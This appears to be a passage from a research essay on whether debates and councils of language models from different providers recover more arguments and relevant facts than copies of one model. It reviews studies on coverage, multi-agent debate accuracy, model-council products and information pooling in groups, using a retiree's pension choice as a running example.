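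Pooling the arguments from all five models raised coverage of the human arguments to 73.9 per cent. This is the closest the evidence comes to showing what several companies' models leave out together. The pool included 98.1 per cent of the arguments made by more than one person and 67.8 per cent of those made by only one. These figures imply that about four-fifths of the distinct human arguments were each made by only one person, so most were of the kind that the models missed more often.

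If models each covered half of the arguments independently, two would together cover 75 per cent and five would cover 97 per cent. The five actual models together covered slightly less than 75 per cent. No two of them can have covered more than all five did, so even the best pair covered less than two independent models would.

Differences in difficulty may explain some of this shortfall, as they did with correlated errors. Suppose every model finds half of the arguments 90 per cent of the time and the other half 10 per cent of the time, and the models are otherwise independent. Each model covers half of the arguments on average, but five together cover only about 70 per cent. Even if this explains the shortfall, both of the retiree's advocates will probably leave out an argument that is hard for every model to find, whether or not their training data overlapped.

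The rise from about 50 to 73.9 per cent when five models' essays were pooled can't be attributed solely to using several companies, because the pool also held five times as many essays as one model's set. Comparing five essays from each of five models with 25 essays from one model would separate the effect of different models from the effect of more attempts.

The type of question also affects coverage. The pool recovered 79.0 per cent of human arguments in yes-or-no debates and 69.7 per cent in open-ended ones. In the Boston Review forums, where writers replied at length, it recovered 63.1 per cent.

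### Would more people have done better?

A model that covers half of the human arguments may do at least as well as five more people would. In the newspaper debates, which sampled up to five writers each, 65.3 per cent of human arguments had no match among the other writers, so only about 35 per cent did. A model asked for variety recovered at least 50 per cent of the distinct arguments in about five essays. On this rough comparison, the model was more likely than the other writers to make a given person's argument.

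The editors probably wanted contributors who disagreed, so these writers may have overlapped less than five people chosen at random would. Even so, the comparison means the study shows only that models' arguments overlap far more than those of invited writers and that even five models together leave out about a quarter of the human arguments, not that a handful of other people would have supplied the missing ones.

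Yang and colleagues made the missing comparison, though on creative tasks. They split human responses into two equal samples and measured how much of one the other covered. Five open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, each generated the same number of responses. The tasks were thinking of unusual uses for objects, listing unrelated words, and writing Harry Potter fan fiction.

| Task | Coverage by other people | Mean coverage by one model, at the higher randomness setting |
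|---|---|---|
| Unusual uses | 88.9% | 49.5% |
| Unrelated words | 89.4% | 55.2% |
| Fan fiction | 88.5% | 53.4% |

Here people clearly did better than the models, and the gap was widest for the responses least like other people's. In fan fiction, the models more often produced text close to passages with the familiar characters, places and dialogue, and more often missed fragmentary prose and passages with characters from outside the books.

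Each additional model increased coverage by less than the one before. All the models pooled together still covered less than the human sample, even though they gave more responses. This suggests that shared gaps remain even after many more attempts, at least among small models doing creative work. A pension debate calls for facts and reasons rather than invention, and stronger models might do better at it.

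### Other ways to measure what is missing

*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a single answer to a contested question represents the range of viewpoints people hold on it, a property called Overton pluralism. Its benchmark, OvertonBench, uses human judgements to determine which viewpoints an answer covers. The study covered 60 questions and eight models, with 1,208 participants representative of the United States. On a scale where 1 means that every viewpoint is represented, the models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41, and DeepSeek V3 scored highest.

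These scores come from answers by one model, so they don't show how much a pair of opposed advocates would cover. They do suggest that a user who asks for a single balanced answer instead of a debate will also miss many arguments.

*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada et al., 2026) introduces PluralEval, a framework that breaks comments from ordinary conversations into small, separate claims and checks which of them a model's answer contains. Its dataset has about 1,200 Reddit threads, which include people whom editors would probably not invite to contribute. Answers covered fewer of the claims when the model knew what the user already believed. If the retiree writes that she is leaning towards the lump sum, both advocates may read this. Assigning each advocate a side might stop them from simply agreeing with her, but it wouldn't necessarily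 stop both from leaving out considerations that fit badly with her view.

Neither benchmark can show whether a model lacks a viewpoint or has it but seldom produces it. *Narrowing the Horizon* (Peter, Simperl and Devlin, 2026) comes closer by comparing post-trained models with their pretrained versions. The researchers asked both versions of models from eight open families for solutions to climate change, using 64 wordings of the request and collecting 50 answers to each wording from every model. They grouped the solutions into 48 topics and estimated how post-training changed the chance of each topic being mentioned, allowing for differences between model families and between wordings.

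If a pretrained model often suggests a solution but its post-trained version rarely does, the omission is unlikely to be due to a lack of knowledge. Peter and colleagues report that a model specialised in climate questions helped preserve a broader range of solutions. Their measure has no human reference, so it cannot detect solutions that the pretrained model already leaves out. A solution may also become rarer because post-training removed bad answers. Many of the prompts were requests for the best or most promising approach in a single sentence, which would encourage selective answers from any model.

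### What remains of the Artificial Hivemind

*Argument Collapse* judged whether arguments matched. *Artificial Hivemind*, the best-known study of similarity between models, instead converted whole answers into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and measured how close they were. On a scale where identical answers score 1, the average similarity between answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When the same model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity between its answers was above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases.

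The main example in the Artificial Hivemind paper was a request for a metaphor about time. Twenty-five models answered 50 times each, and the paper described two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* checked this by labelling what each answer compared time to. In 750 new answers from 15 models, 80.5 per cent used a river and 13.6 per cent used a weaver. In 2,150 answers that the original researchers shared, 90.2 per cent used a river and 3.3 per cent used anything to do with weaving. The answers had one dominant metaphor and many rare alternatives, and time was among the least varied of the 12 topics tested.

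*Artificial Hivemind* compared its similarity scores with those for answers to unrelated requests, which have a median of about 0.11. According to the reanalysis, two answers to the same request score about 0.70 to 0.72 even when they express different ideas, so a score of 0.75 is weak evidence that two models had the same idea.

| Claim | After the reanalysis |
|---|---|
| Metaphors about time form two clusters | Does not survive: there is one dominant idea and a long tail of others |
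| One model gives very similar answers to the same request | The measurement survives, with an average of 0.805 in newer models, but it does not show how many ideas they express |
| Different models converge | Survives in a weaker form: some extra similarity remains after allowing for the shared request |
| Changes in training are needed to restore variety | Unsupported: the paper tested no such change, and rewording the request raised measured variety |

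The current text of *Artificial Hivemind* is more cautious than the wording the reanalysis criticises. It describes two visible regions in a two-dimensional plot and presents training as one part of a broader approach.

Neither paper compared the models' answers with human ones. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so models may be repeating a human habit rather than giving a narrower range of answers than people do. *Argument Collapse* is stronger evidence because it compares models with people and directly judges whether two arguments match.

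If a model already produces rare ideas occasionally, a user who wants better advocates might get those ideas more often by changing the prompt. The reanalysis tested five reworded prompts, including one that told the model to avoid the metaphor most models would choose and one that gave it the persona of a poet known for startling imagery. All five made the embeddings more varied. Among answers that a labelling model could classify, the two strongest prompts reduced the most common idea's share from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent.

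The number of ideas did not clearly rise. The count, which gives rare ideas less weight than common ones, went from 3.34 to about 4, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The reworded prompts also produced many more answers that the labelling model could not assign to any single idea, which makes the count less reliable. A retiree who asks her advocates to be original may get fresher wording but few new considerations.

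Persona prompts had a larger effect in *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026), which compares book reviews by models and people. In every model tested, they increased topic coverage beyond what random sampling achieved, reaching 98.0 per cent for Gemini 2.5 and 62.7 per cent for GPT-4.1. Coverage of perspectives, the combinations of points that make up a whole review, was considerably lower. The pension advocates could similarly mention tax, health cover and the husband's illness separately without connecting them to explain why a woman in her position might want part of the money in cash.

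### Common arguments and good ones

Models may repeat common arguments because their training rewards doing so. Kim and colleagues tested six automatic evaluators, including two reward models, which learn from human preferences to score answers and are used by developers in post-training. Within each debate, the evaluators compared essays that shared a main argument with essays whose main argument was unique.

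All six favoured the shared arguments, in 59.3 to 74.7 per cent of debates among human essays and 61.8 to 72.3 per cent among essays by models. The lowest figure, 59.3 per cent, could be due to chance. When a person and a model made the same main argument, both reward models preferred the model's essay in every debate.

Models would learn to favour common arguments at every company that trains them with similar scores. This fits the evidence, but Kim and colleagues did not train a model to test it. The preference could also affect a debate directly, because an advocate trying to persuade an AI judge would have a reason to choose the familiar argument over the unusual one.

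The evaluators may also have been right to favour shared arguments in many cases. People often repeat an argument because it is good, and an argument that only one person makes may be irrelevant or wrong. One of the six evaluators scored essays on 15 aspects of argument quality, and it also favoured shared arguments in 62 to 64 per cent of debates. Kim and colleagues did not assess accuracy or quality themselves, so we don't know how many of the human arguments the models missed were worth hearing.

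Measured coverage also depends on whose arguments the models are compared with. Contributors to the New York Times and Boston Review write for a living or have some public standing, and they were answering questions about public policy and culture. Their arguments about pensions might say plenty about inequality and self-reliance and nothing about what happens to health cover. People who had taken a lump sum themselves would produce a different list of arguments, and coverage measured against it could be higher or lower.

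These studies also give every human argument the same weight, or group arguments by how many people made them. None of them tests whether a missing point would have changed a particular user's decision. Two advocates could cover 90 per cent of what a hundred people said about pensions, and the retiree could still lose her health cover because of a sentence in one employer's booklet that neither advocate mentioned.

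## Advocates from different providers

If training left a gap in one advocate's knowledge, a model from another company may be able to fill it. Companies choose different text for pretraining, collect different ratings for post-training and write different system prompts, so their models should know different things and raise different objections. Niu and Zhang (2026) argue in *ARMOR-MAD* that when models answer questions as a group, those from different families are more likely than copies to disagree for a good reason, and that their disagreement can expose a doubt that agreement among copies would have hidden.

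Perplexity, an AI search company, gives similar reasons for a product that puts one question to three models. CIOL's trade press article *Perplexity's Model Council aims to fix the model choice problem* reports the company's view that every model has limits. One may miss context, while another may lean towards a particular perspective or fill gaps with confident errors.

Providers also have different commercial interests. Suppose the company behind one advocate earns money from firms that invest lump sums. Its model might play down the monthly pension whichever side it argued, and a second copy would do the same. An advocate from a company with no such income would be less likely to do this. This is plausible, but experiments with mixed groups provide little evidence for it because they mostly use opinion surveys and exam questions, where no provider profits from a particular answer.

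### What mixing changes in an exchange

In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had committees of models discuss 50 opinion questions from international surveys. One committee had three copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, and another had three different GPT-5.6 models. The mixed-family committee combined Terra with Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B and Thinking Machines' Inkling.

Each member first chose one of the survey's options alone and wrote a paragraph explaining why. Members then took turns replying to one another. For each reply, the software told the member to be friendly and seek common ground, told it to be hostile and stress-test the other's position, or gave no instruction about tone. The member also reported how far it agreed with the message it was answering and which option it now chose, but the others saw only its reply. The table shows results for two-member debates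 as percentages of replies.

| Committee | No tone instruction: strongly agree | No tone instruction: leaning disagree | Hostile: strongly agree | Hostile: leaning agree | Hostile: leaning disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 87.3 | 12.3 | 16.7 | 71.3 | 12.0 |
| Same family | 69.7 | 23.7 | 19.3 | 57.7 | 23.0 |
| Mixed families | 66.7 | 21.0 | 9.7 | 46.0 | 43.7 |

The hostile instruction made copies of one model qualify their agreement, but they did not lean towards disagreement any more often. Leaning disagreement rose only in the mixed families, from 21.0 to 43.7 per cent. A separate judge, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, rated a sample of the replies without seeing the members' own labels. Where its ratings differed from those labels, it usually found more agreement than copies of one model had reported, and often more disagreement than the mixed pairs had reported. The true gap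 may therefore be somewhat wider than the table shows.

Yet members seldom changed their answers, even in debates that mixed model families. They ended debates with the option they had started with in 92.2 to 96.6 per cent of cases. Qian concludes that mixing families changes what members say but not which option they choose.

These members were peers who were free to agree, but an advocate told to defend the lump sum has to oppose its rival even if both are copies of the same model. Assigning sides therefore already provides much of the willingness to disagree that mixing providers added here. A second provider might still add different objections, but labels of agreement can't show whether it does.

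A reader can learn from an exchange even when the advocates' answers don't change. In one exchange, Inkling and Terra both completely disagreed from the start that a university education matters more for a boy than for a girl. Terra then challenged two of Inkling's reasons, that university suits everyone and that it is a fundamental right. Inkling accepted both corrections and rewrote its reasons but kept its answer. A reader would have seen two weak arguments corrected, although the study's main measure recorded no change.

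Qian also ran a test closer to assigned advocacy. In 300 cases from the mixed pairs, Qian privately instructed one member to oppose the message it was answering. The other member leaned towards disagreement in 76.0 per cent of its replies, up from 25.7 per cent without the instruction. But it changed its option in only 7.7 per cent of cases, compared with 6.4 per cent without it. Since only mixed pairs took part, the test doesn't show whether a copy of the other member, given the same instruction, would have found weaker objections.

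In one debate, a member that did switch had not considered how people ordinarily read the survey question until its opponent pointed it out. Qian suspects that such discoveries are rare when all members answer the same prompt with much the same knowledge. He recommends giving members different information or tools instead of relying on differences between models, though he has not tested this.

### Accuracy in mixed groups

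Niu and Zhang report better accuracy from groups of different models. They used GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-Plus, from three different companies. In their system, ARMOR-MAD, each model first answers alone, and the system skips the debate if the answers agree sufficiently. Otherwise, the models read one another's reasoning and revise their answers for up to three rounds. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 200 questions from each of four tests: difficult competition mathematics, school word problems, academic subjects (MMLU) and a harder version of MMLU (MMLU-Pro).

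| Method | Models | Competition maths | Word problems | MMLU | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | GPT-4o-mini | 43.0 | 92.0 | 82.0 | 61.5 |
| Vote over five answers | GPT-4o-mini | 50.0 | 94.0 | 84.0 | 66.0 |
| Debate between copies | GPT-4o-mini | 53.5 | 64.5 | 66.5 | 54.0 |
| Debate between copies with varied prompts | GPT-4o-mini | 59.0 | 95.5 | 66.5 | 53.5 |
| Vote without debate | Mixed | 50.5 | 93.0 | 87.5 | 71.5 |
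| Debate on every question | Mixed | 63.5 | 89.0 | 84.5 | 76.0 |
| ARMOR-MAD | Mixed | 65.5 | 96.5 | 90.0 | 81.5 |

Debate between different models beat debate between copies of one model on every test, by 10 to 25 points when neither group had varied prompts or other refinements. But all the single-model methods used GPT-4o-mini, and the table has no results for DeepSeek-V3 or Qwen-Plus alone. If either is much better than GPT-4o-mini at these questions, including it would raise the group's score even if it added no diversity.

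Shared weights can't fully explain the poor results for copies either. Their accuracy on word problems fell to 64.5 per cent in an ordinary debate, but reached 95.5 per cent with prompts for different styles of reasoning. The weights were the same in both, so something about the ordinary debate must have caused much of the drop. Varied prompts made no such difference on the two tests of academic knowledge. Niu and Zhang read this as a sign that prompts can vary how a model reasons but can't supply missing knowledge.

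Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, found that debate often makes mixed groups less accurate. They formed groups of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and compared a vote on the first answers with a vote after two rounds of debate. The table shows accuracy before and after debate for some of the groups.

| Group | Common sense | MMLU | Word problems |
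|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| Two GPT, one Mistral | 74.6 → 72.4 | 82.8 → 80.8 | 93.4 → 93.0 |
| One GPT, two Llama | 66.2 → 64.4 | 65.0 → 68.0 | 88.4 → 92.8 |
| One of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |
| One Llama, two Mistral | 53.4 → 46.8 | 40.0 → 28.0 | 61.0 → 64.8 |

Accuracy fell in 15 of 21 comparisons for the mixed groups, although some of the changes were too small to mean much. It also fell in 6 of 9 comparisons for groups of copies, so mixing models neither caused the declines nor prevented them. Including weaker models did hurt the mixed groups. After debate, only one of them beat three copies of GPT-4o-mini on any test, by 0.2 points.

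Members were most likely to abandon a correct answer when nobody else in the group shared it. Telling them they would earn a payoff for correct answers didn't make them do this less often. An advocate can't abandon its assigned answer, but the retiree might find a weak advocate unconvincing even when it was right.

### Comparing like with like

A mixed group can score higher because its members make different mistakes, because one member is simply better, or because the group has more attempts. Only the first is a benefit of diversity. Mixture-of-Agents is a method that merges answers from several models. Qian, Li and colleagues (2025) showed that a variant called Self-MoA, which merges repeated answers from one strong model, can outperform mixing models. A user with access to the strongest model might therefore gain more by asking it twice than by also consulting a weaker competitor.

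The same trade-off applies to omissions. When the advocates have different miss rates, m₁ and m₂, the formula for a joint miss becomes

P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + r × √(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂))

Suppose a strong model misses 30 per cent of the considerations relevant to the pension and a weaker one from another company misses 50 per cent. Two copies of the strong model, with a correlation of 0.6, would both miss 21.6 per cent. The mixed pair, with a correlation of 0.4, would both miss 24.2 per cent, so the retiree would hear fewer of the relevant considerations even though the pair is more diverse. The mixed pair would do better than the two copies only if its correlation were below about 0.29.

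A fair test would therefore use two models of similar ability and give every group the same number of attempts, the same length limits and the same sources. It would pair each model with itself and with the other, swapping sides so that neither model always had the easier case. For the retiree, it would have to count both correct answers and the considerations that reach her.

Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, come closer to such a test for accuracy. They used Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3-70B, which alone scored 66.5 and 62.9 per cent on MMLU-Pro, and 85.5 and 85.0 per cent on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning. These are the results for two debaters:

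| Pair | MMLU-Pro, with a judge | MMLU-Pro, no judge | CommonsenseQA, with a judge | CommonsenseQA, no judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Qwen | 71.1 | 66.6 | 86.7 | 83.6 |
| Two Llama | 65.6 | 62.0 | 85.3 | 83.7 |
| Qwen and Llama | 72.3 | 65.8 | 86.5 | 81.0 |

How much mixing helped depends on the comparison. On MMLU-Pro with a judge, the mixed pair scored about four points above the average of the two same-model pairs, which suggests that the combination itself helped. But it scored only 1.2 points above two copies of Qwen, which is the comparison that matters to someone who can choose either model. In the other three settings, the mixed pair did slightly or clearly worse than the better same-model pair. The judge was also a Qwen model, which may have affected the results. With groups of three, mixing changed accuracy by less than two points in either direction compared with the best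 group of copies.

Using different providers could still help advocates more. A strong model often answers exam questions correctly on its own, but the retiree wants a list of considerations, and a weaker model can add to that list without outvoting a stronger one. Pooling five companies' models raised coverage of human arguments to 73.9 per cent, though the pool also contained five times as many essays.

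### What councils do with a lone objection

Perplexity's Model Council lets users put one question to several providers' models at once. It launched on 5 February 2026, according to the news site AlgeriaTech. CIOL describes the process in three steps. Three models, such as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0, answer the question simultaneously. A separate synthesiser model reviews their answers and resolves conflicts where it can. The user then gets one answer that marks where the models agreed and diverged. At the time of the article, only subscribers to Perplexity's Max plan could use it.

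Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, released a free program called LLM Council that adds a round of peer review. Tom's Guide explains how it works:

1. The program sends the question to each model separately and shows the answers in tabs.
2. Each model reads the others' answers, without their names, and ranks them.
3. A chairman model combines everything into a single final answer.

Karpathy noticed that models often rank another model's answer above their own. Hiding the models' names prevents favouritism towards a known model, but it can't correct a mistake they share. If most of them have learned a tax rule that has since been repealed, they may rank the one correct answer last.

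In both products, the models answer the same open question without being assigned sides or told to attack one another. To get a mixed-provider debate from ordinary apps, the retiree would have to open two of them, assign each a side and copy the arguments across.

Now suppose she asks a council which pension option is worth more. All three models compare investment returns with life expectancy, and one adds that she should check whether her health cover depends on drawing a monthly pension. In LLM Council, this warning appears in that model's tab. The other models then rank the answers and may prefer one that discusses only money. The chairman combines the three answers into one and may drop the warning, since only one of them includes it. If that happens and the retiree reads only the final answer, she won't see the warning.

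Marking disagreements may not preserve the warning either. The other two models didn't mention the risk to the health cover, so a synthesiser that looks for conflicting claims will find none on this point. A good synthesiser might still recognise the warning as important and put it first. Neither CIOL nor Tom's Guide gives figures on how often a merged answer loses such a point.

Some research systems discard isolated answers on purpose. ARMOR-MAD compares the wording of the models' final responses and gives no weight to any response whose average similarity to the others is below 0.3. Niu and Zhang acknowledge that this can discard the answer of a "lone expert", a model that is right because it has information the others lack. The chance of including such a model is the best reason to pay for a second provider.

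Microsoft's version of Model Council, part of the Researcher tool in Copilot, protects lone objections better. It runs the same question through GPT and Claude, keeps each model's full report, and adds a summary of where they agree, where they diverge and what each uniquely contributes. The warning about health cover belongs in that last category even though no model disputes it. The feature is in an early-access programme, so Microsoft may still change it.

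Researcher also has a Critique mode, in which one provider's model checks another's work. Constellation Research's *Microsoft 365 Copilot's Researcher agent goes multi-model* (2026) reports that a GPT model drafts a response and Claude reviews it by default when model choice is set to automatic. This is closer to opposition than a council of parallel answers, because the second model is asked to find faults. However, a reviewer that starts from a draft about investment returns may only improve that discussion.

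Duke University's *Using an AI Council to Improve Reasoning, Verification and Decision Making* (2026) uses "council" for a structured prompt or workflow in which several AI perspectives, including a sceptic, an accessibility reviewer and a citation checker, evaluate one question. A council in this sense may not involve models from several companies. If a single model plays every role, the council is only a set of persona prompts.

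### How people read agreement

When models from three companies agree, a user can reasonably be more confident than when one model gives the same answer repeatedly. How much more confident depends on how independent the models are. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) works this out for the ideal case. Condorcet's theorem, from 1785, applies when the members of a panel independently choose between two answers and each is more likely to be right than wrong. As the panel grows, the probability that its majority is right approaches 1.

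If each of K advisers is right with probability p, and wrong with probability q = 1 − p, then

P(right, given that all K agree) = 1 / (1 + (q/p)ᴷ)

If advisers are each right 70 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, two who agree are right 84 per cent of the time, and three who agree are right 93 per cent of the time. Shared errors reduce these figures. The next table shows the figure for two advisers at different correlations between their errors. The middle row uses the mean correlation that Kohli found among nine models.

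| Correlation of errors | How often they agree | How often the agreed answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58% | 84% |
| 0.39 | 74% | 77% |
| 1 | 100% | 70% |

Advisers that are more alike agree more often, and their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. The user can see that they agree but not how they reached that agreement.

Agreement between providers can still be useful evidence. On MMLU, Niu and Zhang's system skipped debate on 75 per cent of questions because the models' first answers agreed, and 95.3 per cent of its answers to these were correct. They describe the rule as agreement between two of the three models, but their threshold of 0.67 is slightly more than two thirds, so all three probably had to agree. Some of this accuracy must come from easy questions, which most models get right. Their percentages also imply that 7 of the system's 20 wrong answers on this test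 were to questions on which the models had agreed at the start, and debate could not have corrected these because the system only used it when the models disagreed.

Disagreement is also easy to misread. Sasahara and colleagues calculate how often a user would see a visible split, with at least two advisers on each side:

P(split) = 1 − qᴷ⁻¹(Kp + q) − pᴷ⁻¹(Kq + p)

If five independent advisers are each right 70 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 84 per cent of the time, but the panel splits, with at least two advisers on each side, 44 per cent of the time. With twenty independent advisers who are each right 90 per cent of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, yet the panel still splits about 61 per cent of the time. If individual accuracy is below 80 per cent, a large enough panel will split more often than its majority is right. At 70 per cent accuracy, this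 happens from 14 advisers. A user who treats every split as a sign of failure will therefore distrust many good answers. A user who looks for unanimity may also be reassured by agreement among nearly identical models.

These results come from a mathematical model, not from observing users. Sasahara and colleagues point to experiments by Fehrler, Hochleitner and Janas (2026) in which both individuals and small groups often treated correlated signals as independent. People who make the same mistake with AI advisers would overrate the second row of the table and badly overrate the third.

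In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) tested how people respond to AI panels across three tasks. Small panels improved participants' accuracy compared with a single AI, but larger ones brought no further gain. Participants relied too much on panels that largely agreed. A single dissenting AI reduced the pressure to conform, while wide disagreement confused people. The finding about a single dissenter supports showing the retiree a lone objection, even if she doesn't know whether it is right.

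Sasahara and colleagues suggest that a system answering a factual question could give one reconciled answer, an estimate of confidence, and access to every adviser's verdict. If a minority answer identifies a potentially serious danger, they say the system should keep that warning visible. A council that followed this rule would show the retiree the warning about her health cover next to its conclusion, even if two of its three models had not mentioned it.

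## Advocates with different evidence or different training

An advocate's vendor is a poor guide to its independence, though designers often rely on it. Models from different companies may argue from the same few web pages, and copies of one model can argue from entirely different documents. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) describes a debate system that uses agents from different vendors because differences in pretraining text and architecture should make them less likely to share gaps in knowledge.

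Using different models as advocates is reasonable, but the benefit can be small. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) tested 80 teams of three small open models, with no two models in a team from the same vendor and generation. The teams answered 88.4 per cent of questions correctly after three rounds of debate, compared with 89.4 per cent for a majority vote over nine separate answers from the same models. Accuracy depended on how able the members were, not on how much they differed. Mixed teams did overturn more wrong first-round majorities, 63.7 per cent compared with 42.9 per cent for teams of copies of one model. Every member worked from the same question and had no documents of its own, so the experiment did not test differences in evidence.

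For the retiree, the more useful difference depends on the blind spot:

| Blind spot | Two copies with different documents | Two companies' models with the same documents |
|---|---|---|
| Repealed tax rule | Corrected if either copy finds and trusts the current law | Corrected if one model learned of the repeal in training |
| Loss of health cover | Raised if either copy has the plan's booklet and uses it | Missed if the documents leave it out, unless a model thinks to ask |
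| Cash for the husband's care | Missed unless a document mentions his illness | Raised if one model asks what the money is for |

Different documents are the better remedy for a missing fact. Different training is more promising when the advocates don't know what to look for.

### One agent with the right document

Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, tested how much one member's evidence can affect a group. Three copies of an open model discussed a question and then voted. Some copies had read a short passage, either a true one that supported the right answer or a false one that supported a wrong answer. No copy had instructions to deceive the others.

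On WinoGrande, a test of everyday reasoning with two possible answers, giving the true passage to one of the three copies produced 48 to 81 per cent of the gain from giving it to all three. Giving the false passage to one copy produced 25 to 28 per cent of the loss from giving it to all three. On a set of multi-step factual questions, the ranges were closer, at 27 to 50 per cent for the true passage and 8 to 35 per cent for the false one, and one of the three models tested showed no gap between the two.

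These percentages are shares of two different totals. In WinoGrande debates among five copies with no passages, accuracy was 75 to 87 per cent, so true passages could add at most 13 to 25 points. One informed copy therefore supplied a large part of a fairly small gain. Giving all five copies false passages cut accuracy to between 37 and 58 per cent.

The false passage did limited harm mainly because the two copies that hadn't read it outvoted the one that had. With one misinformed copy in three, debate was never significantly better than a vote without discussion. The retiree has only two advocates, so if one relies on a bad web page, there is no majority to outvote it. Becker and colleagues found that a one-sentence warning that the extra information might be unreliable raised accuracy by up to 18 points when all three copies had read the false passage, and didn't significantly reduce accuracy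 when the passage was true.

### Facts that drop out of a discussion

A document helps the user only if its contents reach her. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this by tracking individual facts. They used GPT-5 to split 710 moral dilemmas from Reddit and 1,044 news stories into short factual statements, and to mark a statement as critical if leaving it out could change a reader's judgment. Each agent received some of the facts and an initial answer of yes or no. The agents then discussed the question for three rounds.

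Before the discussion, the agents' statements contained nearly all the facts they were given. By the third round, 21.7 to 72.4 per cent of the critical facts no longer appeared in any agent's latest message. Reading one another's messages made the loss worse. On the news stories, copies of GPT-4.1 lost 67.8 per cent of critical facts when they all read one another's messages, but 19.2 per cent when they wrote three rounds without contact. The surviving facts tended to be more general than the lost ones.

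Telling the agents to be stubborn kept their positions further apart but hardly changed how many facts remained. Assigning sides to the retiree's advocates could likewise preserve their disagreement while details are still lost.

Wan and colleagues also tried mixing models. On their scale, a score of 1 means that the agents' latest messages together contain all the critical facts. These are the scores for news stories after three rounds:

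| Group | Retention of critical facts |
|---|---|
| GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.357 |
| GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 | 0.598 |
| GPT-4.1 only | 0.322 |
| Gemini 3 only | 0.648 |
| Qwen 3.5 only | 0.715 |

They compare the first two rows and conclude that mixing model families slows the loss. But groups of only Gemini or only Qwen kept more facts than the mixed group, whose score is close to 0.562, the average of the three single-model groups. A simpler explanation may be that most of the mixed group's advantage over the all-GPT group comes from including two models that are better at repeating facts.

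The measure also covers only each round's new messages, while a user who reads the whole transcript still sees what the advocates wrote at the start. A user who skips to the closing arguments may miss those early messages.

### The same problem in human groups

Psychologists had already studied this problem in people. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked groups of four students to choose among three imaginary candidates for student president. Candidate A was the best, with eight good points and four bad ones, while the others each had four good and four bad.

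In some groups, every student read all the information, and 83 per cent of these groups chose A. In the others, each student read all four of A's bad points but only two of its good ones. Together, the students in each group knew every good point, so they could have shared them all by talking. Only 18 per cent of these groups chose A, even though the instructions had warned students that others might have different information.

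Stasser and Titus also expected disagreement to make groups share information more thoroughly, so they gave some groups facts that split the members between the two weaker candidates. These groups chose A, the strongest candidate, 12 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for groups in which most members initially favoured the same weaker candidate. The difference could be due to chance, but the conflict did not bring out the missing facts.

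They offer two reasons why groups neglect what only one member knows. People tend to argue for the option they already prefer. A fact that everyone knows also has more chances to come up. If each of n people who know a fact mentions it with probability p, independently of the others, the group hears it with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each member of a group of four independently has a 40 per cent chance of mentioning a fact they know, the group will discuss a fact 87 per cent of the time when all four know it and 40 per cent of the time when only one does.

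*The Collective Preference for Shared Information* adds a social reason why groups favor shared information: people seem more capable to each other when they mention things the others already know. An AI advocate has no such reputation to protect, but an AI judge may still reward it for making familiar arguments.

Later research supports the basic finding. According to *Consilience* (2026), a 2012 meta-analysis found that groups discussed shared information far more than unique information, and were much less likely to find the right answer when the facts were divided among members. *Diagnosing groups* (Larson, Christensen and colleagues, 1998) found the same preference for shared facts in teams of physicians.

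The formula also shows when separate documents help two advocates. The table gives the expected number of different facts the user hears if each advocate mentions 40 per cent of what it has read, and if each mentions everything.

| What the advocates read | Each mentions 40% | Each reports everything |
|---|---|---|
| The same 10 facts | 6.4 | 10 |
| 10 facts each, 5 of them in common | 7.2 | 15 |
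| 10 facts each, none in common | 8.0 | 20 |
| The same 10 facts divided, 5 each | 4.0 | 10 |

Having the advocates read different sources helps if it brings in new material, and most of that benefit depends on their reporting what they find. Splitting up documents that both could have read makes things worse, so if the retiree already has the booklet, she should give it to both advocates.

### A duty to report

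In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) adapted the student experiment for AI agents. In one task, the agents must choose where to send people during an emergency. One agent knows that a river is just below the level of a bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Neither fact alone rules out the bridge, but together they do. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) points out that in such tasks, asking the same agent repeatedly cannot bring together clues that are divided among several agents.

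Across 15 models and 65 tasks, groups with divided facts were right 30.1 per cent of the time, while single agents with all the facts were right 80.7 per cent of the time. Li and colleagues then tried different procedures on 18 of the tasks:

| Procedure | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Free discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarises each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Each agent shares one or two relevant facts and an objection to the leading option | 80.0% | 72.7% |
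| Each agent's first message includes all its facts | 92.6% | 98.2% |

Once the facts were shared, the models could use them. Making one agent argue against the others worked less reliably. In a separate test on three tasks, a single dissenter raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23.3 to 49.2 per cent but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9 to 30.6 per cent.

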